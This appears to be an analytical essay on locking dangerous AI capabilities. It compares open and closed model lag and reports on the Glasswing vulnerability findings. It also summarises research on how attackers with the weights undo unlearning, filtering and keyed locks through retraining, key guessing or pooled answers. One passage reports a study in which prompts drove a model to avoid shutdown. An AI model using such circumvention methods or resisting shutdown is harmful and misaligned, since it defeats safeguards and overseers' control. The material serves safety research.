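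How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind locked ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into an index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times to allow for uncertainty, and the open model had to beat the closed one in only 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't always release their best models. The comparison may therefore omit models with restricted access.

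AISI's July 2026 estimate covers only cybersecurity. It is based on 70 short tasks and a set of longer simulated attacks, including The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
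| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The last row suggests that this slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. But AISI did not try hard to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It trusts its results on the long attacks less than those on the short tasks, because there are fewer long attacks and they include no active defenders. It also warns that the overall lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

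The next open model, Kimi K3, did not repeat it. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. It scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models with their safeguards off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

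The Decoder suggests an explanation for the lag that favours access controls. American officials accuse Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking answers, so a rival could not have copied many of them. This is speculative, but if it is right, access controls cause part of the lag. Critics then can't assume that open models would stay four months behind if developers removed the controls, because rivals would have more to copy.

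The gap looked smaller by the autumn. In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In November, the testing company Vals reported that a DeepSeek model completed an average of 73 per cent of the tasks in two simulated network attacks, compared with 81 per cent for OpenAI's restricted cyber model, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. These tests differ from AISI's, so they don't give a new estimate of the lag in months.

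### What four months buys

Supporters of default-off access can accept all this and still favor it, because defenders can use the lag, which AISI calls "preparation time", to fix problems.

Suppose defenders get a locked model today and attackers get an equally good open model after a lag *L*. Both can find a certain flaw at once, and the defender needs a time *P* to patch it. Without a lock, attackers can exploit the flaw for the whole of *P*. With a lock, they can exploit it only for whatever part of *P* is left after *L*, so the lock saves *P* or *L*, whichever is shorter. If *L* is four months, the flaw is open to attack for these periods:

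| | Patching takes two weeks | Patching takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| No lock | Two weeks | Six months |
| Lock, defender has access | None | Two months |
| Lock, defender has no access | Two weeks, starting in month four | Six months, starting in month four |

The quick defender avoids two weeks of danger with more than three months to spare, while the slow one avoids four months but still faces two more. The six-month lag in Epoch's stricter estimate would protect the slow defender completely. Anthropic expected models as capable as Mythos to become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*.

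The last row is the critics' best reply. An organisation outside the programme gets no benefit beyond the delay, unless a participant fixes software that it uses. A head start is therefore a good argument for locking out attackers but not defenders, and the argument gets stronger as more defenders get early access.

Real patching also involves more than one flaw. If a small team needs two weeks for each flaw and can't work on several at once, it will fix about eight in four months, however many the model finds. When a better model arrives, developers need more time to patch the new flaws it finds. OpenAI said in November that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 "novel" flaws in Firefox, according to The Vanguard USA, although Firefox's developers had already used Mythos to search it.

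Some advocates of open weights doubt that the head start mattered much. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought this would look like an acceleration of existing risks. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. After "Black October", a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

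The calm in September does not show that open access to Mythos would have been harmless in April. Glasswing's first members had been searching for flaws for more than four months by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, so the calm could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that they had fixed the worst problems in time. Lambert makes the better point that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from a visitor's computer through Firefox, but a real attacker would still have to get people to visit it.

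### The Glasswing count

Anthropic's partners used their head start with Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026, according to Anthropic figures reported by Help Net Security. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities had a critical or high severity rating.

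The partner figure is a minimum, because Anthropic had data from only some partners. But Help Net Security does not report how the flaws were verified or how many were fixed. Two partners who found the same flaw in shared software might both have counted it.

Some partners did fix what they found. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws, and Cloudflare, an internet services company, found 2,000, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. Anthropic also pointed to a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks with more than five times as many patches as usual.

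Progress on open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself and counts separately, was much slower. By early June, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 97. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed the public records again in September for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. Of 26,153 findings, only 2,736 had reached Anthropic's disclosure ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, which is still less than 2 per cent of the findings.

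Anthropic blames the delay mainly on the need for people to check each finding before disclosing it. The checking seems necessary, because among flaws with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5 per cent critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that severe. Much open-source software therefore seems to belong in the slow column of the table above, where a four-month lead ends before the patch arrives.

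The 129,000 figure also doesn't measure what wider access would have achieved. Glasswing's partners are unusual, since large software companies have more code to search and more staff to search it than a hospital does. Nobody knows how many of the same flaws they would have found with models already on sale. With wider access, more organisations could have checked and fixed their own software without waiting for Anthropic's reviewers. But they might also have sent volunteer maintainers more reports than they could handle, while attackers searched the same code. A fairer test would compare organisations that joined in April with similar ones that joined in June, and count how many of each group's flaws attackers later exploited.

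## Does a lock hold against someone who has the weights?

A head start over attackers lasts only until they unlock the model themselves. An outsider with only an account has to try to unlock it where the provider can see, but someone who has the weights can retrain them in private. A lock built into the weights may still help if removing it takes more data, computing power or skill than the attacker has, so its strength depends on the attacker.

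### Never learned, deleted or hidden

A model may be unable to answer questions about virology because the developer filtered the subject out of its training data. An attacker would then have to teach it virology, which takes text on the subject and the computing power to train on it. But a model trained on cell biology and chemistry already has much of the background knowledge required.

A developer can also delete a GRAM model's virology module before publishing the model. An attacker then has to retrain the model to restore the missing knowledge, which will be faster if the remaining weights hold some of the virology. That is a real possibility, because half of GRAM's virology batches also update the core weights. Deletion doesn't help against a thief who copies the provider's complete GRAM model, because that copy includes the modules and the thief can switch them on.

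The knowledge may also still be in the file, hidden by a password, by later training or by a secret arrangement of the weights. An attacker then doesn't have to teach the model any virology, only retrain it to change whatever stops it from using that knowledge, which may take very few examples. The attacker might also look for the key.

ADALOC doesn't fit neatly into any of these cases, because it deletes the values of the most influential 5 per cent of the weights and leaves the rest intact.

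Asking the model questions won't reveal whether a capability is absent or hidden, because the model answers poorly either way. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", recommends retraining the model and comparing it with one that never saw the relevant data. If the model regains the capability more easily than the comparison model acquires it, the developer had only hidden it.

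### Retraining GRAM, filtered and unlearned models

Early locks relied on training a model to use an ability only when the prompt contained a password, but researchers found in 2024 that a little fine-tuning often made the ability available without the password.

Unlearning has much the same weakness. Roland and colleagues compared it with GRAM and filtering in their experiment on children's stories. The attacker had the weights and 128 short passages (about 33,000 tokens) from each withheld topic. The compute ratios below are for the withheld topics, and a ratio of 1 equals the baseline.

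| Method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering (never learned) | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM (deleted) | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning (hidden) | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Training on this small amount of text almost completely undid unlearning. The filtered model also improved, as any model would when trained on a new topic. GRAM improved about as much as the filtered model, which suggests that little knowledge of the withheld topics remained in its core.

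In the test with real scientific papers and a model of 800 million weights, the attacker had 512 longer passages on each withheld subject, or about half a million tokens. That is roughly 1.3 per cent of the researchers' training text on the subject. GRAM again resisted about as well as filtering, while retraining reversed most of the unlearning. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary and expect even filtered models to recover partially if the attacker has substantially more data or computing power.

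They also found that GRAM and filtering resisted attack better as the models grew, but this trend partly reflects how they set up the test. The attacker had half a million tokens at every model size, while the amount of restricted text in training grew with the model. By my arithmetic, the attacker had about 20 per cent as much text on each subject as the smallest model's training data, but only about 0.2 per cent as much as the largest's. A real attacker who stole a larger model would presumably collect more text.

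Other researchers have since confirmed that unlearning is weak. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared it with filtering the training text of a model with 1.8 billion weights. Restoring medical knowledge took 1.5 times as many tokens after filtering out whole documents as after unlearning, and 13 times as many after filtering out individual medical tokens. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also found that safeguards added after training leave harmful knowledge in the weights, where attackers can still reach it.

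### How well filtering holds up

GRAM is meant to imitate filtering, so the evidence on filtering suggests the best GRAM could do with accurately labelled data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result. It trained models with 6.9 billion weights after removing texts on dual-use biology, then tested them with questions that are a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The attacker had the weights and up to 300 million tokens of related text, about 600 times as much as in GRAM's test. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining, over ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training.

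Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found much weaker protection. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then counted how many tokens from PubMed, a database of medical research, an attacker needed to bring the filtered model's loss on such text down to that of an unfiltered model. For a model with about a billion weights, the attacker needed 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

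This is 3,000 times less training than O'Brien and colleagues tested, but the two studies measure different things. The unfiltered model in *DETER* had learned from educational web pages, so research papers were somewhat unfamiliar to it too. A filtered model could probably catch up partly by getting used to how such papers are written, without learning much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues instead asked the models questions, which is closer to what an attacker would care about. Neither figure is an estimate of how much training it takes to restore a dangerous capability.

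Glarou and Jaggi also tried to make filtering stronger. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The table shows how many tokens the attacker then needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss.

| Weights in the model | Filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during training |
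|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

Unlearning does slightly better than filtering here only because the researchers applied it to a model they had already filtered. Suppression does far better than either, and its advantage grows with model size. Still, 2 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the largest model's training data. In a longer attack on the two largest models, suppression ended up no better on medical questions than removing individual medical tokens.

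Filtering also looks fragile in models that work with proteins instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at tasks involving viruses, but that retraining on the removed proteins restored almost all of their performance. Larger models needed more computing to recover, but the paper estimates from published timings that one full retraining run costs about $50.

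An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Another kind of safeguard helped against this, but none of the defences they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied information. Filtering therefore protects better against people who don't know what information to look for than against experts who can find it.

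### Three tests of a rearranged model

El Feghali and colleagues tested their lock with the 180-million-weight model that had memorised the 400 invented people.

In one test, an attacker with no part of the key retrained the public version on the biographies of 200 of these people. After 100 passes through the data, the model answered every question about those 200 people correctly and none about the other 200. A model with no earlier training on any of the biographies did equally well, so the hidden knowledge in the file gave the attacker no advantage.

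Another attacker had no biographies but knew part of the key. The researchers tested 100 random portions of each size. The model recalled almost nothing until the attacker knew more than 90 per cent of the key, and then accuracy rose steeply. So half the key, if an employee leaked it, would be of little use on its own.

The third attacker had neither the biographies nor the key, and used the size of the weights to guess which ones the key moves. Training on the private data tends to leave these weights smaller than the others. The researchers made the attack easier by telling the attacker how large the key was and how it grouped the weights. The attacker picked as many groups as the key used, and about 54 per cent of the picks were right, which gives an F1 score of about 54 per cent. In a model with three keys, the best overall attack had an F1 score of only about 41 per cent.

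An attacker who knows which weights move would still have to work out where they go. This key swaps 878 pairs of neurons, and those 1,756 neurons can be paired in more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways. But El Feghali and colleagues warn that a stronger attacker could narrow the search by combining the traces in the weights with other clues.

### Why invented people favour the defender

Invented biographies are good for detecting leaks because nobody can guess the facts in them. For the same reason, they are a poor test of whether someone could restore a useful skill. Knowing about 200 of these people doesn't help an attacker learn about the other 200, so an attacker who starts with half the data can never get further than half. In virology, by contrast, many facts about one virus apply to its relatives. Much of the subject is also in public journals, so an attacker can teach it to the model without recovering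 anything hidden.

El Feghali and colleagues contrast their result with password-locked models, which attackers could unlock with a modest share of the private data. The comparison isn't quite fair, because their own model hid unrelated facts rather than skills. A better test would use the model that learned Spanish behind a key. If its public version learned Spanish from new text faster than an ordinary model did, the hidden Spanish would be helping the attacker. The three published attacks all use the biographies, so they don't show whether the lock would hold for the abilities that matter most.

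### Filling the gaps in an ADALOC model

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* tested ADALOC against an attacker who knew the model's architecture and had the whole locked model and up to 20 per cent of the data for the task. The attacker could retrain the model but did not have the missing values.

| Picture set | Random guessing | Best result for the attacker | With the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 28.3% | 92.60% |
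| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 26.6% | 91.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 6.1% | 88.88% |

The attacker did better than chance but never came close to a usable classifier. I suspect the attack was weak, however. A fifth of CIFAR-10's training set is 10,000 labelled pictures. ADALOC's designers built their classifiers by adapting ordinary pre-trained networks, and anyone with that many pictures could do the same, probably with much better results than 26.6 per cent. Either the locked model is a worse starting point than an ordinary one, or a more determined attacker could have got better results from it.

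The designers tested only retraining. For other attacks, such as adding adapters, they rely on an earlier analysis of CoreLocker. They also do not consider attackers who exploit the rule for choosing the key, although the rule is public and the zeros show which weights were chosen. There are no results for models that write text.

### What a larger budget could do

A student could collect about half a million tokens in an afternoon. An intelligence agency that has stolen a frontier model can afford to buy the journals, hire virologists to choose the best texts and run the retraining hundreds of times.

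The GRAM experiments give some evidence of what happens when nobody limits the data, though they did not test attacks. When the researchers used an adapter to teach a filtered model virology from all 40 million tokens on the subject, it did about as well as a model that had seen the text from the start. Roland and colleagues present this as a convenient way for developers to add a capability, but a thief with the same papers could do it too. The papers came from Europe PMC, a public archive, and amounted to a quarter of 1 per cent of the general training text.

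In the largest attack on filtered text models, O'Brien and colleagues allowed 300 million tokens, about 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion used to train each model. The same share of Gemini Ultra's estimated training cost would be roughly $110,000. A government could easily afford that, so surviving such an attack does not show that a lock can stop a government.

The lock may still stop people who lack the money, training texts or skill to retrain a large model, and they far outnumber intelligence agencies. They get no virology from a filtered model. But if one capable person breaks the lock on a published model and shares the result, the others can download it.

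### Why none of this is a cryptographic proof

Cryptographers often try to prove that anyone who breaks a lock could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve quickly. No such proof exists for any of the locks in this section. The tests show only that particular attacks failed, so a better attack might still work.

Unlike with encryption, an attacker doesn't need the exact key. In the toy version of ADALOC, the owner hid the weights −3 and 2, leaving (−0.1, 0, 0, −0.1). A thief who replaces the zeros with −0.5 and 0.5 has guessed both values wrong, but the model now scores the cat 0.4 and the dog −0.6, so it labels both correctly. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* cites an estimate that cracking a multi-layer network could take the IBM Summit supercomputer millions of years. That is not very reassuring if many other sets of weights would work nearly as well as the original.

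In the partial-key test of the Tiered Language Model, a key that was 85 per cent right was almost as useless as one that was 5 per cent right, which looks more like cryptography. But the test measured only whether the model's answers were correct. With a good cipher, an attacker gets no sign of any kind that a guess is getting closer. El Feghali and colleagues have not shown this for their lock, and they say their results are not a formal guarantee.

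*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that even a proof that the weights contain no information about the dangerous data would not show that a model resists tampering. Such a proof covers what the released model reveals, but not how fast the model changes when someone trains it. The difference shows up in two toy models that answer a question with *c* × *w*, where training can change only *w*. The right answer is 1, but both models start with *w* = 0, so both answer 0 and hold no information about the right answer. In one model *c* is 1, and in the other it is 10. A training step changes *w* in proportion to *c*, and the answer then changes by *c* times as much, so the same step moves the answer 100 times further when *c* is 10. A filtered model with excellent general knowledge of biology might similarly learn the dangerous material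 quickly.

### Easy for the owner, easy for the thief

Developers want models that they and their customers can adapt with little data, and so do thieves. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) distinguishes authorised steerability, which is how reliably a model's builders can change its behaviour, from unauthorised steerability, which is how reliably attackers can.

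He tested this with an open model from Alibaba, Qwen3-30B Instruct, in 76 scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by avoiding being shut down. A short instruction in favour of finishing the task at all costs produced such behaviour in 81.69 per cent of valid answers. A short instruction against it reduced the figure to 2.82 per cent. Both instructions changed the prompt, not the weights, so the results provide no direct evidence about locks. They do show that the same kind of tool can work about as well for causing bad behaviour as for preventing it.

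The public version of the Tiered Language Model learned the 200 biographies about as quickly as an ordinary model. This helps a hospital that wants to train it on local guidelines, but also an attacker with a collection of virology papers. Suppression during training makes the model slow to learn medicine, so both the attacker and the hospital have to supply more text.

A good lock would let people with the key adapt the model easily but make this hard for everyone else, which is ADALOC's aim. The owner starts an update from the correct values of the missing weights, while the thief starts from zeros. The results above suggest that this difference matters a lot for image classifiers, at least against the attacker ADALOC's designers chose.

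Hoscilowicz also discusses releasing models that break when someone tries to fine-tune them, but he considers this a deterrent, not a full defence. He argues that keeping the weights private is currently the only widely used way to keep a model easy for its builders to steer but harder for attackers.

### What each lock has withstood

The published tests of GRAM, Tiered Language Models and ADALOC come from the people who designed these locks. The independent work from 2026 covers filtering and unlearning, so it is only indirect evidence about the locks. The attacker has the weights in every row of the table.

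| Lock | State of the capability | What else the attacker had | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password in the prompt | Hidden | A few good examples | Often restored |
| Unlearning | Hidden | About 33,000 tokens per topic | Almost fully restored |
| Filtering, 6.9 billion weights | Never learned | Up to 300 million tokens | Substantial resistance, but not when the attacker also supplied information in the prompt |
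| Filtering, about 1 billion weights | Never learned | 100,000 tokens of medical papers | Matched an unfiltered model's loss on such papers |
| Filtering with suppression, about 1 billion weights | Never learned, and suppressed | 2.09 million tokens of medical papers | Matched an unfiltered model's loss on such papers |
| GRAM without the module | Deleted | About 0.5 million tokens per subject | Resisted about as well as filtering |
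| Tiered Language Model | Hidden | Half of the invented biographies | Recovered none of the other half |
| Tiered Language Model | Hidden | Up to 90% of the key | Recovered almost nothing |
| ADALOC | Partly deleted | Up to 20% of the task's data | 6.1% to 28.3% accuracy, against 88.88% to 92.60% with the key |

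## Can a capability be withheld without damaging others?

An access control that makes a model worse at permitted work is a poor one, even if nobody can bypass it. Some vaccines use a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions into a patient's cells, so their designers must know how viruses enter cells and how the immune system recognises them. Someone designing a biological weapon needs much of the same knowledge. *Biosecurity risks associated with vaccine platform technologies* (2022), published in *Vaccine*, warns that work on such vaccines could inform or enable the engineering of pathogens. If a developer removes the virology that a weapon-maker would want, the model may also get worse at designing vaccines.

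Dangerous and harmless science share vocabulary, sentence patterns and steps of reasoning, according to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers call this overlap "entanglement". The same weights handle both kinds of science, so changing them to make a model worse at one tends to make it worse at the other.

### How damage spreads to neighbouring subjects

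Ordinary tests can miss this damage when it appears only in questions that touch on the removed subject. The 2024 paper *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* examined an unlearning method called RMU, which scrambles a model's internal signals on texts about the unwanted subject. A model treated with RMU to forget hazardous biology kept nearly all of its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The researchers then replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19. This change shouldn't affect anyone who knows the right answer, but the treated model's accuracy fell by nearly 30 per cent in college biology and by 28 per cent overall.

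Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether entanglement causes such damage. They trained six models with 254 million weights on the same Wikipedia articles. They varied how much of the training used selective gradient masking, the method of Shilov and colleagues described earlier, which keeps biology apart from other subjects. The amount ranged from none for one model to all of the training for another. They then used three unlearning methods to remove biology from each model.

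Under two of the three methods, the models whose biology knowledge was most separate lost only about a quarter as much performance on other subjects for the same amount of biology removed. Under the third, the advantage was small and uncertain. Medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are closest to biology, showed the same pattern under two methods and no clear pattern under the other. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other things besides entanglement. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a developer can reduce the damage by separating subjects before anyone needs to remove one.

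The damage from unlearning also depends on how close other knowledge is to the removed subject. *PreUnlearn* (2026) found that unlearning did the most damage to the nearest knowledge and the least to the most distant, for every model and method it tried. The amount of damage varied with the subject removed. Across 100 sets of text, one method did 2.15 times as much damage in the worst case as in the mildest. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) mathematically derives a similar effect of distance for much simpler models, where the harm concentrates on examples that the model represents similarly to the removed ones. A lock on virology is therefore more likely to worsen a model's answers for an immunologist than for a historian.

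*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes leaving the hazardous knowledge in the model and training it to selectively refuse hazardous questions. This may avoid damaging the model's abilities in neighbouring subjects, but anyone who steals the weights also gets the hazardous knowledge.

### One model with 84 dials

GRAM and the Tiered Language Model have to separate subjects during training. Vanagas and colleagues instead adapt a finished model once, then look for settings that weaken its performance on a chosen subject, which they call capability-gated deployment.

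Their main model, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, has 28 layers, and the MLP in each layer contains three large tables of weights. That makes 84 tables. The researchers rewrite each table *W* as a sum of simple pieces in a fixed order:

*W*(*r*) = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*ᵣ*a*ᵣ

Each *a* is a row of numbers, each *b* is a column, and multiplying the two gives a table the same size as *W*. The privilege level, *r*, sets how many pieces the model uses. At the highest level it uses all of them, and at lower levels it drops pieces from the end of the list, so any computation possible at a low level remains possible at a higher one. With 84 privilege levels set independently, each to one of ten values, there are 10⁸⁴ configurations.

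Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) introduced the dial in *No More, No Less*. Removing pieces from an ordinary model soon ruins it, so they fine-tune the model to tolerate the removals. Every training step uses both the full model and a version with all the dials turned down to the same random level. Vanagas and colleagues alternate these steps with ones that turn down only one to three dials, because that is closer to the configurations they want to use.

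Each user's configuration then serves as their capability profile, and all users share one set of weights. Adding a new kind of user requires a new search for settings but no further training. The whole procedure took about 45 hours of GPU time for one model.

Rauba and colleagues reported suppressing chemistry, or chemistry and biology together, in a 500-million-weight model without hurting its other scores. A second paper, by Vanagas and colleagues, shares an author with the first and asks what happens when a provider combines restrictions that it chose separately.

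### Combining restrictions and pooling answers

Suppose a model has only three dials, each with settings from 1 to 10. A profile without virology might be (3, 10, 10), and one without hacking might be (10, 10, 4). To withhold both subjects from the same user, the provider takes the lower setting of each dial, which gives (3, 10, 4), the meet of the two profiles. If two users, one with each profile, share their answers, the provider should instead consider the higher setting of each dial. This gives the join, (10, 10, 10), which is the unrestricted model.

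In symbols, if *c*(*k*) and *d*(*k*) are the levels of dial *k* in two profiles, then

- the meet is (*c* ∧ *d*)(*k*) = min{*c*(*k*), *d*(*k*)}
- the join is (*c* ∨ *d*)(*k*) = max{*c*(*k*), *d*(*k*)}

The provider has to check how useful the model is for permitted work when several restrictions apply at once. A user under all of them has less of the model to work with than a user under any one, so any damage to permitted work will probably be worst for that user.

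Security is a problem when users work together. A user without virology access can ask a user who has it to put a virology question to the model, and no dial setting prevents this. The provider can only hope to protect a subject that it withholds from everyone in the group. Suppose it withholds virology from one user with (3, 10, 10) and from another with (10, 3, 10). Each profile may pass its own test, but their join, which takes the higher setting of each dial, is the full model. The two users can't run that model, because they only see answers from the two weakened versions. But those versions may fail on different questions, so the pair could answer more virology questions than either user alone. A provider could avoid this by using the same dial settings whenever it withholds virology, because any join of those profiles would then keep the restriction.

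Adding restrictions for a user should make access safer. If turning a dial down never raises accuracy on hazardous questions, then accuracy under two restrictions together is no higher than under either alone, and a subject that one restriction withholds stays withheld when the provider adds another. Vanagas and colleagues sum this up by saying that security composes. Simple arithmetic shows that usefulness does not compose in the same way.

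### Why harmless restrictions can add up

A model answers a multiple-choice question by scoring each option and choosing the one with the highest score. The margin is the correct option's score minus the highest score among the wrong options. Suppose the margin is 3, and each of two restrictions reduces it by 2.

| Restrictions | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Right |
| Either one | 3 − 2 = 1 | Right |
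| Both | 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 | Wrong |

Neither restriction alone lowers the score on a test that counts right answers. If every question had a margin of 3, the model would score 100 per cent with either restriction alone and 0 per cent with both together. The same thing happens whenever the margin is *m* and each restriction reduces it by *t*, where *m*/2 < *t* < *m*.

Vanagas and colleagues use this construction to prove that the loss from each restriction alone puts no useful limit on the loss from both together. Two restrictions that each cause no loss on the test can cause a total loss when combined. Their effects on the margin add, so this requires no complicated interaction between them.

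Testing every pair of restrictions wouldn't be enough either. If the margin is 5 and each restriction lowers it by 2, the model still works under any two restrictions, with a margin of 1, but fails under three. A provider that recorded margins could anticipate the harm, because the margins would shrink before any answers changed.

### What happened on new questions

For the hazardous subjects, Vanagas and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) as a stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* held back 122 especially sensitive biology questions. Two models scored about the same on these as on the published ones, both before and after unlearning.

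The permitted subjects came from MMLU. College biology, college chemistry and college computer science were closely related to the hazardous subjects, while philosophy, American history, international law and macroeconomics were distant from them.

The researchers split every set of questions in half and used only the first half to search for profiles. The search rewarded lower scores on a hazardous subject, but only down to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because a model can't reliably score below that without knowing the right answers. It heavily penalised losses of more than one point on the permitted subjects. Profiles were also supposed to keep perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, within 10 per cent of its original value. The researchers then tested the chosen profiles once on the second half.

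The table shows how many percentage points Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell, first on the search half and then on the held-out half. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Restriction | Its own hazardous questions | Neighbouring subjects | Distant subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 → 3.8 | −2.9 → 1.7 | 0.4 → 2.9 |
| Chemistry | 16.0 → 5.3 | −1.7 → 2.3 | 0.2 → 2.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 → −1.0 | −2.3 → 0.6 | −0.4 → −1.9 |

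On the half of the questions used for the search, every restriction appeared to remove some dangerous knowledge and improve performance in neighbouring subjects. On new questions, the biology and chemistry restrictions removed far less and did some harm to neighbouring subjects, while the cybersecurity restriction removed no dangerous knowledge. A search through many configurations favours those that do well by chance on the questions it uses, and that advantage doesn't carry over to new questions.

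None of these profiles withholds much of the dangerous capability. On the held-out half, the unrestricted model scored 40.1 points above guessing in hazardous biology, and the restriction removed only 3.8 of those points. The losses in neighbouring subjects are uncertain. Scores there move in steps of about 0.6 points, which implies only about 170 questions in each half, so a loss of 1.7 points is three questions. The experiment is better evidence of how restrictions combine than of whether dials can withhold a dangerous capability.

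With all three restrictions on, Qwen's held-out loss on neighbouring subjects rose to 4.1 points, and its perplexity was 37 per cent higher than the original model's. The margin effect also appeared in individual answers. Of 92 neighbouring-subject questions that Qwen got right under the biology restriction alone and under the chemistry restriction alone, it got three wrong with both on.

The clearest case was the second model, SmolLM2-1.7B. No single restriction changed its score on the distant subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points. This drop grew slightly on new questions, whereas most of the other effects shrank or reversed.

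No combination of separately chosen restrictions kept perplexity within the 10 per cent limit in either model. Searching for the whole combination at once found some that did. A provider could therefore search for each combination it needs, but it would lose much of the convenience of composing profiles, because three restricted subjects have seven possible combinations and ten have 1,023.

Unlearning has a similar problem when a developer removes one thing after another. *FIT to Forget* (2026) found that a single removal had little effect on a model, while 25 in a row caused a rapid decline. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that successive removals also did more damage than separate ones that removed about as much. Some of this damage seems avoidable. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026)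 restricts each new change so that it barely disturbs the earlier ones, and reports that the model stays more useful without retaining more of what was removed.

### Does security really compose?

The proof that security composes assumes that turning a dial down never makes the model better at hazardous questions. Vanagas and colleagues found this assumption false. They measured 2,016 effects of turning down a single dial, and 383 were increases in accuracy, of up to 4.3 points.

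The proof needs the assumption only when restrictions are combined, where the violations were milder. On new questions, adding a restriction never restored more than 2.4 points of what an earlier one had removed, and none of these reversals was statistically significant. If such reversals are at most *ξ* points, the guarantee still holds to within *ξ* points.

Results on the search half had suggested the opposite, that a combined profile is usually weaker than one of its component restrictions. In Qwen, this was true in 102 of 180 comparisons on the search half but only 35 on the held-out half. The search half had overstated the strength of single restrictions, which made the combinations look worse by comparison. In SmolLM2, the count fell from 25 of 36 to 17 of 36. That is still almost half, so combining restrictions tends to preserve their security but doesn't always.

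The researchers also tested whether the restrictions remove knowledge or only stop the model from reporting it. They trained a simple classifier to read the answer from the model's internal numbers. Under the biology and chemistry restrictions, the classifier's accuracy on new questions fell nearly as much as the model's own. This suggests that these restrictions remove knowledge, although a more powerful classifier might find some that this one missed.

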